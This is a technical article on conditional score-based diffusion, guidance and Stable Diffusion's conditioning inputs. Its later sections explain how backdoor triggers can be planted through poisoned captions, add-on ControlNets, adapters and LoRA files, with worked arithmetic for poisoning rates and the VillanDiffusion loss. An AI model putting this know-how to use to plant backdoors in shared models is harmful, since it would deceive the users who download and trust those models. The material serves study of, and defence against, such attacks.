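# Conditional image generation with score-based diffusion models, and how conditioning inputs can carry backdoor triggers

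## How a score-based diffusion model makes an image, and how a condition changes it

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. One example is Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image system. An unconditional diffusion model produces a picture that resembles its training data, but the user can't choose which picture. A conditional model takes an additional input, called the condition, that steers every step of the noise removal. The condition may be a caption, a class label, an edge map or another picture.

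A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Even an unconditional model can have a backdoor, because the trigger can be in the random noise from which generation begins. Each condition adds another input where an attacker can put a trigger. How much this helps the attacker depends on how the condition affects the model's computation, which uses a quantity called the score.

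### Noise and the score

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling pictures. Take a training image x_0, written as a long list of pixel values, and draw a list ε of the same length from a standard Gaussian distribution. The noisy image at noise level t is

x_t = α_t·x_0 + σ_t·ε

Here α_t scales the image and σ_t scales the noise added to it. At t = 0 there is almost no noise, and by the last level, T, the image is almost entirely noise. Some models reduce α_t as σ_t rises, so that their squares always add up to 1. Others keep α_t at 1 and increase σ_t until the noise is much stronger than the image. The two designs were developed separately, but *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed that both are cases of a single continuous process.

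At each noise level t, the noisy images have a probability density, p_t(x). The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x). It has the same dimensions as the image and gives, for each pixel, the direction and strength of the change that would make the noisy image more probable. The score is practical to work with because it doesn't depend on the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, which is infeasible to compute for images.

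The density p_t is still unknown, so nobody can simply compute the score. What makes these models practical is that a network trained only to guess the noise in a picture ends up estimating the score. To see why, fix one clean image x_0. Its noisy versions follow a Gaussian with mean α_t·x_0 and standard deviation σ_t, and the gradient of a Gaussian's log density is easy to write down:

∇ log p(x_t | x_0) = −(x_t − α_t·x_0)/σ_t² = −ε/σ_t

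Many different clean images could have led to the same x_t. The score of the whole noisy distribution is the average of these individual gradients, with each clean image weighted by its probability given x_t:

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −E[ε | x_t]/σ_t

The score is therefore the average noise in pictures that look like x_t, divided by −σ_t, where σ_t is the noise level. The denoiser is a network trained to output a guess ε_θ(x_t, t) that minimises the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖². The best guess under squared error is the average of the quantity being guessed, here E[ε | x_t], so dividing the network's output by −σ_t gives an estimate of the score.

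Song and colleagues write the training loss directly in terms of the score. A network s_θ(x_t, t) minimises

E[ λ(t)·‖s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇ log p(x_t | x_0)‖² ]

where the average runs over noise levels, training images and noise, and λ(t) is a positive weight for each noise level. Since the gradient inside the bars equals −ε/σ_t, this is noise prediction again with a different weighting. With enough data and a large enough network, the minimiser equals the true score for almost every x and t.

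The relation between the score and the best guess of the noise can be checked in one dimension. Suppose the "images" are single numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, and α_t² + σ_t² = 1. Then x_t is also a standard Gaussian variable, and its score is −x_t. The best guess of the noise in x_t is σ_t·x_t, and dividing this by −σ_t gives −x_t, which matches the score.

### Running the process backwards

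In the continuous version, a stochastic differential equation describes the spoiling. This is an equation for a quantity that drifts while random jolts push it about:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

The function f is the drift, g(t) sets the strength of the noise at time t, and dw stands for the jolts. None of this needs training. Anderson proved in 1982 that such a process has an exact reverse, which Song and colleagues took as their recipe for generation:

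dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)²·∇ log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

Every term on the right-hand side is known except the score, which we get from the denoiser. Time now runs from T down to 0, so dt is negative and cancels the minus sign in front of the score, and the score term moves the array towards more probable images. A program starts with random noise, runs the denoiser on it, converts the prediction into a score, moves the array slightly, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level.

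There is also a version without fresh noise, an ordinary differential equation:

dx = [f(x, t) − ½·g(t)²·∇ log p_t(x)] dt

The stochastic and ordinary differential equations produce different individual trajectories but the same distribution of images at every noise level. With the ordinary equation, the same starting noise, and the same condition if there is one, always lead to the same image. Solving it also takes less computation. The stochastic samplers that Song and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, took 1,000 or 2,000 steps. A general-purpose solver for the ordinary equation could cut the number of network evaluations by over 90% without visibly harming the images.

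Later papers often use the term "velocity" rather than "score", but the difference is mostly in terminology. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats step-by-step denoising, score estimation and flow along a learned velocity field as mathematically equivalent descriptions of how noise turns into data. A formula for steering the score therefore has a counterpart in the other two.

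### One score for each condition

To generate images that match a condition c, such as the caption "a dog on a beach", the model samples from p(x | c). The reverse equations stay the same, except that the conditional score, ∇ log p_t(x | c), replaces ∇ log p_t(x). The model therefore has to learn a separate score function for every c. It does this with a single network that takes c as an input along with the noisy image and the noise level.

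The usual training method hardly changes. Each training example pairs an image with its condition c. The program adds noise to the image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image and c. The conditional density p_t(x | c) does not appear in the loss, so it is not obvious that this works. Researchers had been using the method without a proof until *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Batzolis, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2021) proved that the ordinary denoising loss on these pairs has the same minimiser as a loss that compares the network with the true conditional score.

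This follows from applying the earlier averaging argument to one condition at a time. Among all training cases with the same x_t and the same c, the best guess under squared error is the average noise, E[ε | x_t, c]. Because the noise was drawn independently of the condition, the gradient for a single clean image is still −ε/σ_t, and averaging this gradient over those cases gives the score of p_t(x | c). Batzolis and colleagues also prove that, under technical assumptions, the estimate converges to the true conditional score as the number of samples grows.

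They compare this with a method that adds noise to both the condition and the image, which makes sense when the condition is a picture, as in sharpening a blurred photograph or turning an edge drawing into an image. Noise in the condition may make learning easier, but the network then learns the score given a noisy condition, which only approximates the score given the original condition. They propose adding noise to the condition more slowly than to the image, to balance the learning error against the approximation error.

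The average in the proof is taken over the images paired with c in the training data, so someone who can change those pairs can change the score for c. Caption poisoning relies on this. However, the theorem describes an ideal minimiser. A real network shares its parameters among millions of captions, and most captions occur once or never in the training data, so altering the pairs for one caption may also affect similar captions or may have no effect.

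A conditional score does not have to come from a network trained on pairs. By Bayes' rule, p(x | c) = p(x)·p(c | x)/p(c). Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x. The last term does not depend on x and vanishes, which leaves

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The same identity holds at every noise level. The first term on the right is the unconditional score. The second is the gradient of a classifier, a function that takes a noisy image and gives the probability that it matches c. Song and colleagues used this identity to steer a model trained without conditions. They trained a separate classifier on noisy CIFAR-10 images and used it to generate automobiles and horses. They used related methods to fill in missing parts of photographs and colour greyscale ones.

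### Guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, took the Bayes identity and put a number in front of the classifier term:

∇ log p(x) + s·∇ log p(c | x)

This method is called classifier guidance, and at s = 1 it is Bayes' rule. Since s·∇ log p(c | x) is the gradient of log p(c | x)^s, raising s is equivalent to using a sharper classifier, which steers sampling more strongly toward images that the classifier labels as c with high confidence.

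With perfect networks, s = 1 would be the right choice, but in practice it was too small. Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unconditional model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50% on the finished images, but the images did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100%. Increasing the scale from 1 to 10 also lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 33.0 to 12.0. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network represents them, and lower is better.

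Guidance also makes the images less varied. Dhariwal and Nichol tested this on a model already conditioned on class labels. They measured recall, which is how much of the range of real images the model covers, and precision, which is the share of generated images that look like real ones. Recall fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.52 at a scale of 1 and 0.32 at a scale of 10, while precision rose from 0.69 to 0.82 and then 0.88. FID, which depends on both, was best at an intermediate scale.

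Classifier guidance has an awkward requirement: the classifier has to work on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one will not do. It also raises a suspicion. Following the gradient of a classifier is a standard way to fool that classifier, and perhaps guided images scored well for that reason. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier. Turn the Bayes identity round, and write s_∅ for the unconditional score and s_c for the conditional one:

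∇ log p(c | x) = s_c − s_∅

A model that can estimate both scores thus already contains an implicit classifier. Substituting the difference into the formula for classifier guidance gives the guided score

s_∅ + w(s_c − s_∅)

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the condition has no effect, at w = 1 the result is the ordinary conditional score, and above 1 the sampler goes further in the direction in which the condition points, away from the unconditional prediction.

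One network can supply both scores. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the condition with an empty token for a random share of the examples, so that the network also learned to denoise without one. They tried shares of 10%, 20% and 50%; 10% and 20% did about equally well, and 50% did consistently worse. Each generation step runs the network twice, once with the condition and once without. The difference between the two learned scores need not be the gradient of any classifier, because the network's output is not constrained to be a gradient. Ho and Salimans count this as an advantage, since their sampler is therefore not attacking a classifier. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the classifier-free method gives significantly better images in practice.

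Papers define w differently, so a scale quoted without its formula is ambiguous. Ho and Salimans write (1 + w)·s_c − w·s_∅, up to the factor that turns noise predictions into scores, so their w is one less than the w used here, and their w = 0 is the plain conditional model. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) uses an equivalent form that starts from the conditional prediction, and it replaces the empty caption with a "negative prompt", a description of what the user does not want. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) uses s_∅ + w(s_c − s_∅), written with velocities. It also describes models with guidance built in during training, which have no scale for the user to set back to 1.

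The figures below are from the 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet model that Ho and Salimans trained with an empty condition 10% of the time. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier can label the images confidently and when they cover many classes, but it does not measure variety within a class.

| w in s_∅ + w(s_c − s_∅) | w in (1 + w)·s_c − w·s_∅ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
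|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

A touch of guidance improves both measures. After that the images become easier to recognise and less like the real collection in their spread.

The arithmetic of guidance is easiest to follow with a single number x in place of an image. Suppose that at some noise level the unconditional score is s_∅ = −x and the conditional score is s_c = −(x − 1). These are the scores of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 0 and at 1. (The values are for illustration and do not come from a trained model.) The difference s_c − s_∅ is 1 wherever x happens to be, so the condition amounts to a constant push to the right. The guided score is

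−x + w·1 = −(x − w)

and this is the score of a Gaussian with variance 1 centred at w. At w = 1 the centre is at 1, where the condition puts it. At w = 7.5 the centre is at 7.5, which is 6.5 standard deviations further out. A much weaker condition, one that moved the centre by only 0.2, would move it by 1.5 at the same scale.

This amplification occurs at one noise level. It does not imply that the finished images follow a Gaussian centred at 7.5, because generation passes through many noise levels, with different scores at each. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guidance does not sample from the density proportional to p(x)·p(c | x)^w, the original distribution tilted towards images that fit the condition, although people often explain it that way. The guided score at a given noise level comes from adding noise first and then tilting. To sample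 from the tilted distribution, the reverse process would need the score from tilting first and then adding noise, which is different.

In the simplest example from Chidambaram and colleagues, the two classes do not overlap. Every image in the first class has probability 1 of belonging to it, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the tilted distribution is the same for every positive w. But as w grows, the guided sampler concentrates its samples at the edge of the class farthest from the other class. For two overlapping Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 1 and −1, they show that the finished sample lies beyond √w with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows, with w defined as in Ho and Salimans. These effects occur even with perfect scores. If the scores have any error, however small, a large enough w in some cases drives the samples out of the data distribution,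 which fits the distorted images that users see at extreme settings.

It is less certain how far these results apply to real image collections, because the proofs concern very simple distributions. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes in many dimensions and finds the crowding at the edge only for what it calls surface classes. Two classes on a line are both surface classes. The effect also depends on when guidance acts. *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* (2024) tests this on CIFAR-10 by using a constant scale of 1.15 and switching guidance off for one stretch of 50 time steps at a time. Switching it off early improved the FID, but switching it off late made it much worse. A one-step calculation can therefore show how strongly a condition pushes, but the final image still has to be measured.

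### Backdoors

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes a typical backdoor attack on a diffusion model. An attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. A user downloads it, checks the quality of its images on ordinary inputs and keeps it if the results match those of a normal model. The planted behaviour shows only when the input contains the trigger, which can be a word, a character, a patch or a pattern. The model then produces the attacker's chosen target, which can be one fixed image, a kind of object or a style. According to *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024), these models are exposed because their training data comes from many open sources and people share finished models freely.

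For an attack that works through training data, the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target. It depends on how a study decides whether an output counts, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. Clean behaviour is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker needs it to stay good because careful users check it. Chou and colleagues measure clean behaviour by FID and the triggered output by its squared difference from the target image.

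In an unconditional model the trigger has to go into the starting noise. The attacker trains the model to turn ordinary noise into ordinary images, and noise shifted by the trigger pattern into the target. Chou and colleagues found that the factor of ½ in the ordinary differential equation makes an earlier attack of this type, BadDiffusion, fail with samplers that use that equation. The larger practical difficulty is that the software ordinarily draws the starting noise at random, so an attacker needs some control over the software or its settings to place a trigger there. A trigger in a caption can instead reach the model through text that people type, copy and share.

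Guidance also treats a trigger in the noisy image differently from one in the caption. The network runs once with the condition and once without it. The noisy image goes into both runs, but the caption goes into only the first. Any effect of a trigger in the caption is therefore contained in the difference s_c − s_∅, and the sampler multiplies it by w along with the rest of the caption's effect. Experiments would have to show whether a planted trigger needs this amplification to work.

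Backdoor and adversarial attacks both use an input that makes a model misbehave, but Truong and colleagues distinguish them by whether the attacker changes the model's parameters. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training objective, which alters the parameters the model learns. In an adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for a change to the input, often a small perturbation, that exploits a weakness the model already has. Testing the same input on an untampered copy of the model usually shows which attack it is, because an adversarial example still works there, while a backdoor trigger, such as an odd word or a patch of pixels, doesn't.

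## Stable Diffusion: the parts through which conditions enter

Stable Diffusion consists of several networks that run as one program. Suppose a user gives it the caption "a red bicycle against a brick wall", an edge map of the bicycle's outline, and a photograph whose colours and style the result should follow. In version 1.5, the caption goes to a text encoder that comes with the model. The edge map goes to a ControlNet and the photograph to an image-prompt adapter, both of which the user has to install as add-ons. All three inputs affect the same denoiser at every step but enter it in different places.

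### The latent image

Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, instead of on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and a decoder that turns the latent back into a picture. They then trained the diffusion model on latents, which takes far less computation. For a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The mathematics of the score is the same, except that the noisy latent z_t replaces the noisy image x_t. Generation starts from 16,384 random numbers, and the decoder runs once, after the last denoising step.

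The denoiser is a U-Net. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) describes it as 12 encoder blocks that shrink the grid in stages from 64 × 64 to 8 × 8, a middle block, and 12 decoder blocks that enlarge it again. Skip connections carry features from the encoder blocks to the decoder blocks. In an unconditional model, this network takes only the noisy latent and the noise level, so every condition needs an additional input.

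### The caption

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The software splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the encoder turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder takes at most 77 tokens. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) gives this limit as one reason later models moved to other encoders. The encoder runs once on the caption and once on the empty caption used for guidance, and the denoiser uses the same vectors at every step.

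The vectors enter the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which Rombach and colleagues added to the network for this purpose. Each layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The queries Q come from the image features, one for each position on the grid. The keys K and values V come from the caption, one of each per token. For each position, the layer takes the dot product of the query with every key to get a matching score for each token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the values.

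If a caption had only two tokens, "red" and "bicycle", and a grid position had scaled scores of 0 for "red" and 2 for "bicycle", the softmax would give weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. The position would therefore receive mostly the "bicycle" value. Another position could have the opposite weights. At full resolution there are 4,096 positions and 77 tokens, and the weights change from step to step because the queries depend on the noisy latent.

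Multiplying the image features by the learned matrix W_Q gives the queries Q, and multiplying the caption vectors by the learned matrices W_K and W_V gives the keys K and values V. W_V therefore determines what content a word adds to the picture, and W_K determines where that content goes.

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion instead uses the pretrained CLIP encoder and keeps it frozen, so its parameters don't change during training. The denoiser has learned to use only the encoder's output vectors, so any encoder that outputs 77 vectors of the right length can replace CLIP without causing an error. Some attacks on the text path rely on this.

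### The edge map

Captions are poorly suited to specifying exact outlines, so Zhang and colleagues developed ControlNet to add control maps to Stable Diffusion. The largest datasets for a particular kind of map had about 100,000 examples, roughly 50,000 times fewer than the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Continuing to train the whole model on so little data can erase much of what it has learned. ControlNet therefore freezes the U-Net and trains a copy of its 12 encoder blocks and middle block.

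A small network of four convolution layers first turns the 512 × 512 edge map into a 64 × 64 grid of features, c. For a single block of the U-Net, F, with input x, the combined output is

y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here Θ is the frozen parameters and Θ_c is the copy's parameters, which equal Θ when training starts. Z₁ and Z₂ are "zero convolutions", layers whose weights and biases all start at zero, so the second term is zero at first and the model produces the same images as before. In Stable Diffusion, the copy's outputs are added to the 12 skip connections and the middle block.

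A connection whose weights all start at zero can still learn. If a layer's output is w·x, its derivative with respect to w is x, which need not be zero when w is. The outgoing connection Z₂ therefore changes at the first training step. Once its weights are no longer zero, the error signal passes through it, and the copy and Z₁ start to learn as well. Zhang and colleagues found that the images stayed good throughout training. At first they did not match the control map, but they began to match it quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 training steps.

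Unlike the text encoder, the ControlNet has to run at every step, because it takes the current noisy latent, the noise level and the caption vectors along with the map. Guidance multiplies the difference between a run with the caption and a run without it, and the software can add the ControlNet's output to both runs or only to the run with the caption. Zhang and colleagues report that when the caption is empty, adding the output to both runs makes them identical, which removes guidance. Adding it to only one makes guidance very strong. They chose to add it to one and adjusted the strength of each connection to the resolution of its block. How strongly guidance amplifies something in a control map, including a trigger, therefore depends on which runs receive the ControlNet's output and how strong its connections are.

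Training a ControlNet can take little data and computing power. Zhang and colleagues got usable results from fewer than 50,000 examples, and a ControlNet for depth maps that they trained on a single consumer graphics card gave results competitive with those of models trained on large computing clusters. *OmniControlNet* (2024), which proposes a single replacement for all ControlNets, points out that each kind of map needs its own ControlNet and its own program to extract the map from a photograph. A user who works with edges, depth and poses may therefore have three ControlNets from three different people. Checking that the base model's file is authentic would not reveal a backdoor in any of them, because a ControlNet leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and alters the image by adding to the features that they produce.

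### The reference picture

The photograph in the example should set the colours and style without determining the layout. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an add-on for this. CLIP's image encoder, also frozen, condenses the photograph into one vector. A small trained network then turns that vector into four vectors, each the same length as the caption vectors.

The simple option would be to append these four vectors to the 77 from the caption. Earlier adapters did so, and the results followed the photograph only loosely. Ye and colleagues put this down to W_K and W_V, which had learned to handle text. They gave the photograph its own cross-attention layer beside each existing one, with new matrices for the keys and values but the same queries, and added the two outputs:

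Z_new = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ·Attention(Q, K′, V′)

K′ and V′ come from the photograph. The user can set the weight λ, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary text-to-image model again, as *Exploring Textual Semantics Diversity for Image Transmission in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) notes when it uses the adapter to reconstruct transmitted pictures. Because each term has its own softmax, adding words to the caption does not reduce the attention weight on the photograph's four vectors.

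The adapter has about 22 million parameters. It works without retraining on other models fine-tuned from the same base, so one adapter file can end up in many different models. It can also run alongside a ControlNet.

The image-prompt adapter's four vectors can carry the style and content of a photograph but not its exact pixels. Inpainting, which fills a hole in a picture, and most other editing must keep the rest of the picture in place, so models for these tasks use channel concatenation. The program compresses the picture into a latent z_pic and stacks it on the noisy latent. The denoiser's input becomes (z_t, z_pic), with eight numbers at each grid position instead of four. The denoiser receives z_pic at every step, with each part of the picture at its own position. A small patch in one corner therefore keeps its place on the grid, whereas the adapter blends it into a description of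 the whole photograph.

A model can use both concatenation and cross-attention. *Learning from Rendering* (2025), which adds heavy rain to street scenes for testing self-driving cars, concatenates the latent of a masked image and sends a latent of the rain through cross-attention. Concatenation requires changing the denoiser's first layer to accept the extra channels, then training the denoiser further. The result is a complete editing or inpainting model rather than a small add-on.

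### Small weight add-ons

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes how the model responds to its existing inputs, without adding a new one. A LoRA file stores two thin matrices, A and B, instead of a new version of a weight matrix W, and the software uses W + BA in place of W. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be.

In the biggest version of Stable Diffusion 3, the hidden features have 2,432 dimensions, so a square weight matrix has about 5.9 million entries. With a rank of 128, the LoRA matrices A and B together have about 620,000, roughly a tenth as many. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA matrices of this rank on all linear layers to tune the model towards images that people prefer. Users mostly download LoRA files to get a particular style or character, but a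 LoRA file can also change the cross-attention matrices and so alter what a word in the caption produces.

### Stable Diffusion 3

A later version, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), added a second text encoder and made the U-Net three times larger. For the next version, Esser and colleagues replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, and used three frozen text encoders: OpenAI's CLIP, a larger open reproduction called OpenCLIP, and T5, a language model from Google.

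For each token, the two CLIP encoders produce vectors of 768 and 1,280 numbers. The program joins them into one vector of 2,048 and pads it with zeros to 4,096, the length of a T5 vector. It then appends the 77 T5 vectors to the 77 CLIP vectors to form a sequence of 154. The CLIP encoders also produce a single vector of 2,048 numbers that summarizes the whole caption. Every block of the denoiser uses this vector, together with the noise level, to scale and shift the features.

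The program also converts the latent into tokens, one for each patch of 2 × 2 positions, which makes 4,096 image tokens for a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Each block then computes attention over the image and text tokens together, with separate weight matrices for the two kinds. This joint attention lets information flow both ways, so the vectors for "red" and "bicycle" change from block to block as the image tokens act on them. In the older design, information flows only from the caption to the image, and the caption vectors are the same at every layer. When Esser and colleagues trained the alternatives on the same captioned images, joint attention did better than a transformer with cross-attention.

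Stable Diffusion 3 was trained with the output of each of its three text encoders blanked independently, with a probability of 46.4%. All three are blank in 0.464³, or about 10%, of cases, and the model learns the unconditional score from these. The training also lets the finished model work with any subset of the encoders. T5 has 4.7 billion parameters and takes up 19 GB of memory, against 0.5 GB and 2.8 GB for the two CLIP encoders, which gives people a reason to leave it out. Human raters preferred the model without T5 to the full model 50% of the time on visual quality, 46% on following the caption and 38% on rendering written words. A trigger that acted only through T5 would have no effect when the model runs without T5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still uses the same three encoders, according to *DiT-Reward* (2026).

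ControlNets also exist for transformers. *OmniRSI* (2026), a satellite and aerial image generator, has a control branch of 12 transformer modules whose outputs go into the main network's image tokens. The branch receives only the caption's summary vector, whereas the original ControlNet copies the U-Net's cross-attention layers and so receives every caption token.

### Open models in 2026

The newest open models have replaced their multiple text encoders with a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. *DiTailed* (2026) contrasts Stable Diffusion 3 and the first Flux model, which combine CLIP and T5, with Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which takes its caption vectors from a vision-language model. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for this choice: the model's representations of words and pictures already match, it handles language about as well as a text-only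 model, and it can take in a picture to be edited. The encoder need not be huge. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7.4-billion-parameter denoiser that uses the final-layer vectors of a 2.6-billion-parameter vision-language model.

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how this design handles a reference picture. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, encodes the caption and the picture. The program keeps the text vectors but replaces the picture vectors with the picture's latent from the autoencoder, then joins the latent and the text vectors into one sequence for a transformer with joint attention. The same model generates and edits images without a separate adapter. The picture may also influence the output indirectly, because a vision-language model's text vectors can depend on a picture processed with the text.

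The Qwen team put another network before the encoder, a 9-billion-parameter language model called the Prompt Enhancer. They trained it to rewrite short requests as detailed captions, and rewarded it for rewrites that led to better images. The encoder can therefore receive different text from what the user typed. A rewriter might remove an odd word that serves as a trigger, but it is also a trained component that could add words. Captions have also become longer. The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy* gives a limit of 1,000 tokens, compared with 77 for CLIP.

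Models now commonly accept several reference images at once. Black Forest Labs (2025) built FLUX.2 around Mistral's 24-billion-parameter vision-language model. FLUX.2 accepts up to ten reference images, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* reports the same limit for Qwen-Image-2.1, which has a 7-billion-parameter denoiser. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an even smaller open model, with 5.6 billion parameters and the same ten-image limit. Its users can draw boxes to place objects or confine an edit to one area. Ideogram 4.0 also accepts boxes, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*.

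When the base model accepts reference pictures itself, users have one less reason to download an adapter from a stranger, but people still exchange other files. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion parameters, not counting its text encoder, and users can make their own LoRA files for it, according to Clubic's *Pas besoin d’un PC de luxe... Cette IA génère des images bluffantes*. People also republish whole models. Hugging Face's *FLUX.2 dev* repository, for example, offers a repackaged copy of the open version of FLUX.2 with a duplicate weight file removed to save memory. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code or training data documentation for the original, so even that is hard to inspect.

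Commercial services accept much the same inputs. OpenAI's Images 2.6 can start from a rough sketch and lets users mark the part of a picture to change, as Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes a paid interface that supports editing and multiple references, and a license that lets companies fine-tune the weights. Someone using such a service over the internet can choose the caption and the pictures but cannot swap the text encoder or add a ControlNet from elsewhere. To plant a backdoor in the service, an outsider would have to reach the company's training data or systems.

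### Who controls each input

An unconditional model's only input is the starting noise, in the first row of the table below, and whoever trained the denoiser trained everything that processes that noise. The user supplies the other inputs and may have copied a caption from a website or gotten an image from someone else. The networks that process these inputs often come from different developers. LoRA files are not inputs, so the table omits them, but users commonly download them separately, and a LoRA file can change how the denoiser treats every input listed.

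| Input | Who supplies it at use | Who trained the part that reads it | Separate download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The software, at random; the user can often fix the random seed | The base model's developer | No |
| Caption | The user, sometimes through a program that rewrites it | Often another organisation for the text encoder (OpenAI for CLIP, Google for T5); the base model's developer for the attention layers | Usually comes with the model, but as a separate part that users can replace |
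| Control map | The user, who often extracts it from a photograph with another program | The ControlNet's author, who may be an individual | Yes, usually one for each kind of map |
| Reference picture, through an adapter | The user | OpenAI or another CLIP developer for the image encoder; the adapter's author for the rest | Yes |
| Reference picture, in models such as Qwen-Image-2.0 | The user | The base model's developer | No |
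| Picture to be edited or filled in, by concatenation | The user | Whoever trained the denoiser further for editing | Yes, as a complete model |

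## Poisoned captions: why a condition lets training data alone plant a trigger

Suppose an attacker can add pictures and captions to a training set but can't change the training program. In 100 of the set's 10,000 pairs, the picture is the attacker's target and the caption contains a trigger, a made-up word that appears in no other caption. An unconditional model that fitted the pictures perfectly would produce the target at random in 1% of its images, and no one could make it do so on purpose.

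A conditional model learns a separate distribution for each condition. Treat "the caption contains the trigger" as the condition, and the share of target images is

p(target | trigger) = (pairs with the trigger and the target)/(pairs with the trigger) = 100/100 = 1

None of the 9,900 captions without the trigger is paired with the target, so the target's probability given those captions is 0. A perfectly fitted conditional model therefore always produces the target when the caption contains the trigger and never otherwise. The attacker has created a complete backdoor by changing only the training data.

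If 50 of the clean captions also contain the trigger, the rate falls to 100/150, or 67%. The size of the training set doesn't appear in this fraction. With 10 million pairs instead of 10,000, the unconditional model would produce the target 0.001% of the time, but the conditional model's rate under the trigger would still be 67%. Only clean pairs whose captions contain the trigger lower this rate, so an attacker who chooses a rare word needs few poisoned pairs.

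An attacker who controls only the training data can't plant a trigger in the starting noise in this way. A training set contains pictures and captions but no noise. The training program draws the noise itself, independently of the picture, so the attacker can't tie an added picture to a particular noise pattern. Attacks that use the starting noise have to change the training program.

### The score under a trigger

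If every pair with the trigger has the same picture y, the score under the trigger is simply the gradient for a single clean image, with y as that image:

∇ log p_t(x_t | trigger) = (α_t·y − x_t)/σ_t²

For an ordinary caption, the score averages over the many clean pictures that could lie under the noise. Here there is only one. Subtracting the noise that the score implies gives an estimate of the clean picture:

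(x_t + σ_t²·score)/α_t = y

The estimate is y for every x_t. For example, suppose the picture is a single number, y = 2, and the noise level has α_t = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8. At x_t = 5, the score is (1.2 − 5)/0.64, or about −5.9, and the estimate is (5 − 3.8)/0.6 = 2. At x_t = −3, the score is about 6.6, and the estimate is (−3 + 4.2)/0.6 = 2. Every denoising step uses the same estimate, so the sampler reaches y from any starting noise as σ_t shrinks to zero.

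The ordinary training loss is enough to produce this score. If the clean picture is always y, outputting this score brings the loss to exactly zero. If the pictures vary, the loss can't reach zero, because the noisy image doesn't fully determine which picture lies under the noise. In this sense, a single fixed target is easier to learn than an ordinary subject.

*VillanDiffusion* uses the same loss for its caption triggers. For a clean picture with caption c, and the target y with the triggered caption c′, Chou and colleagues minimise

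η_c·‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + η_p·‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, c′)‖²

Here x_t and y_t are the noisy versions of the clean picture and the target, and η_c and η_p are weights. Both terms are the usual noise-prediction error. If the weights are equal, an unmodified training program would compute the same sum from a dataset that contained both pairs. But their loss for triggers in the starting noise adds the trigger pattern to the noisy picture and changes the noise that the network has to predict, which no dataset could make an unmodified program do.

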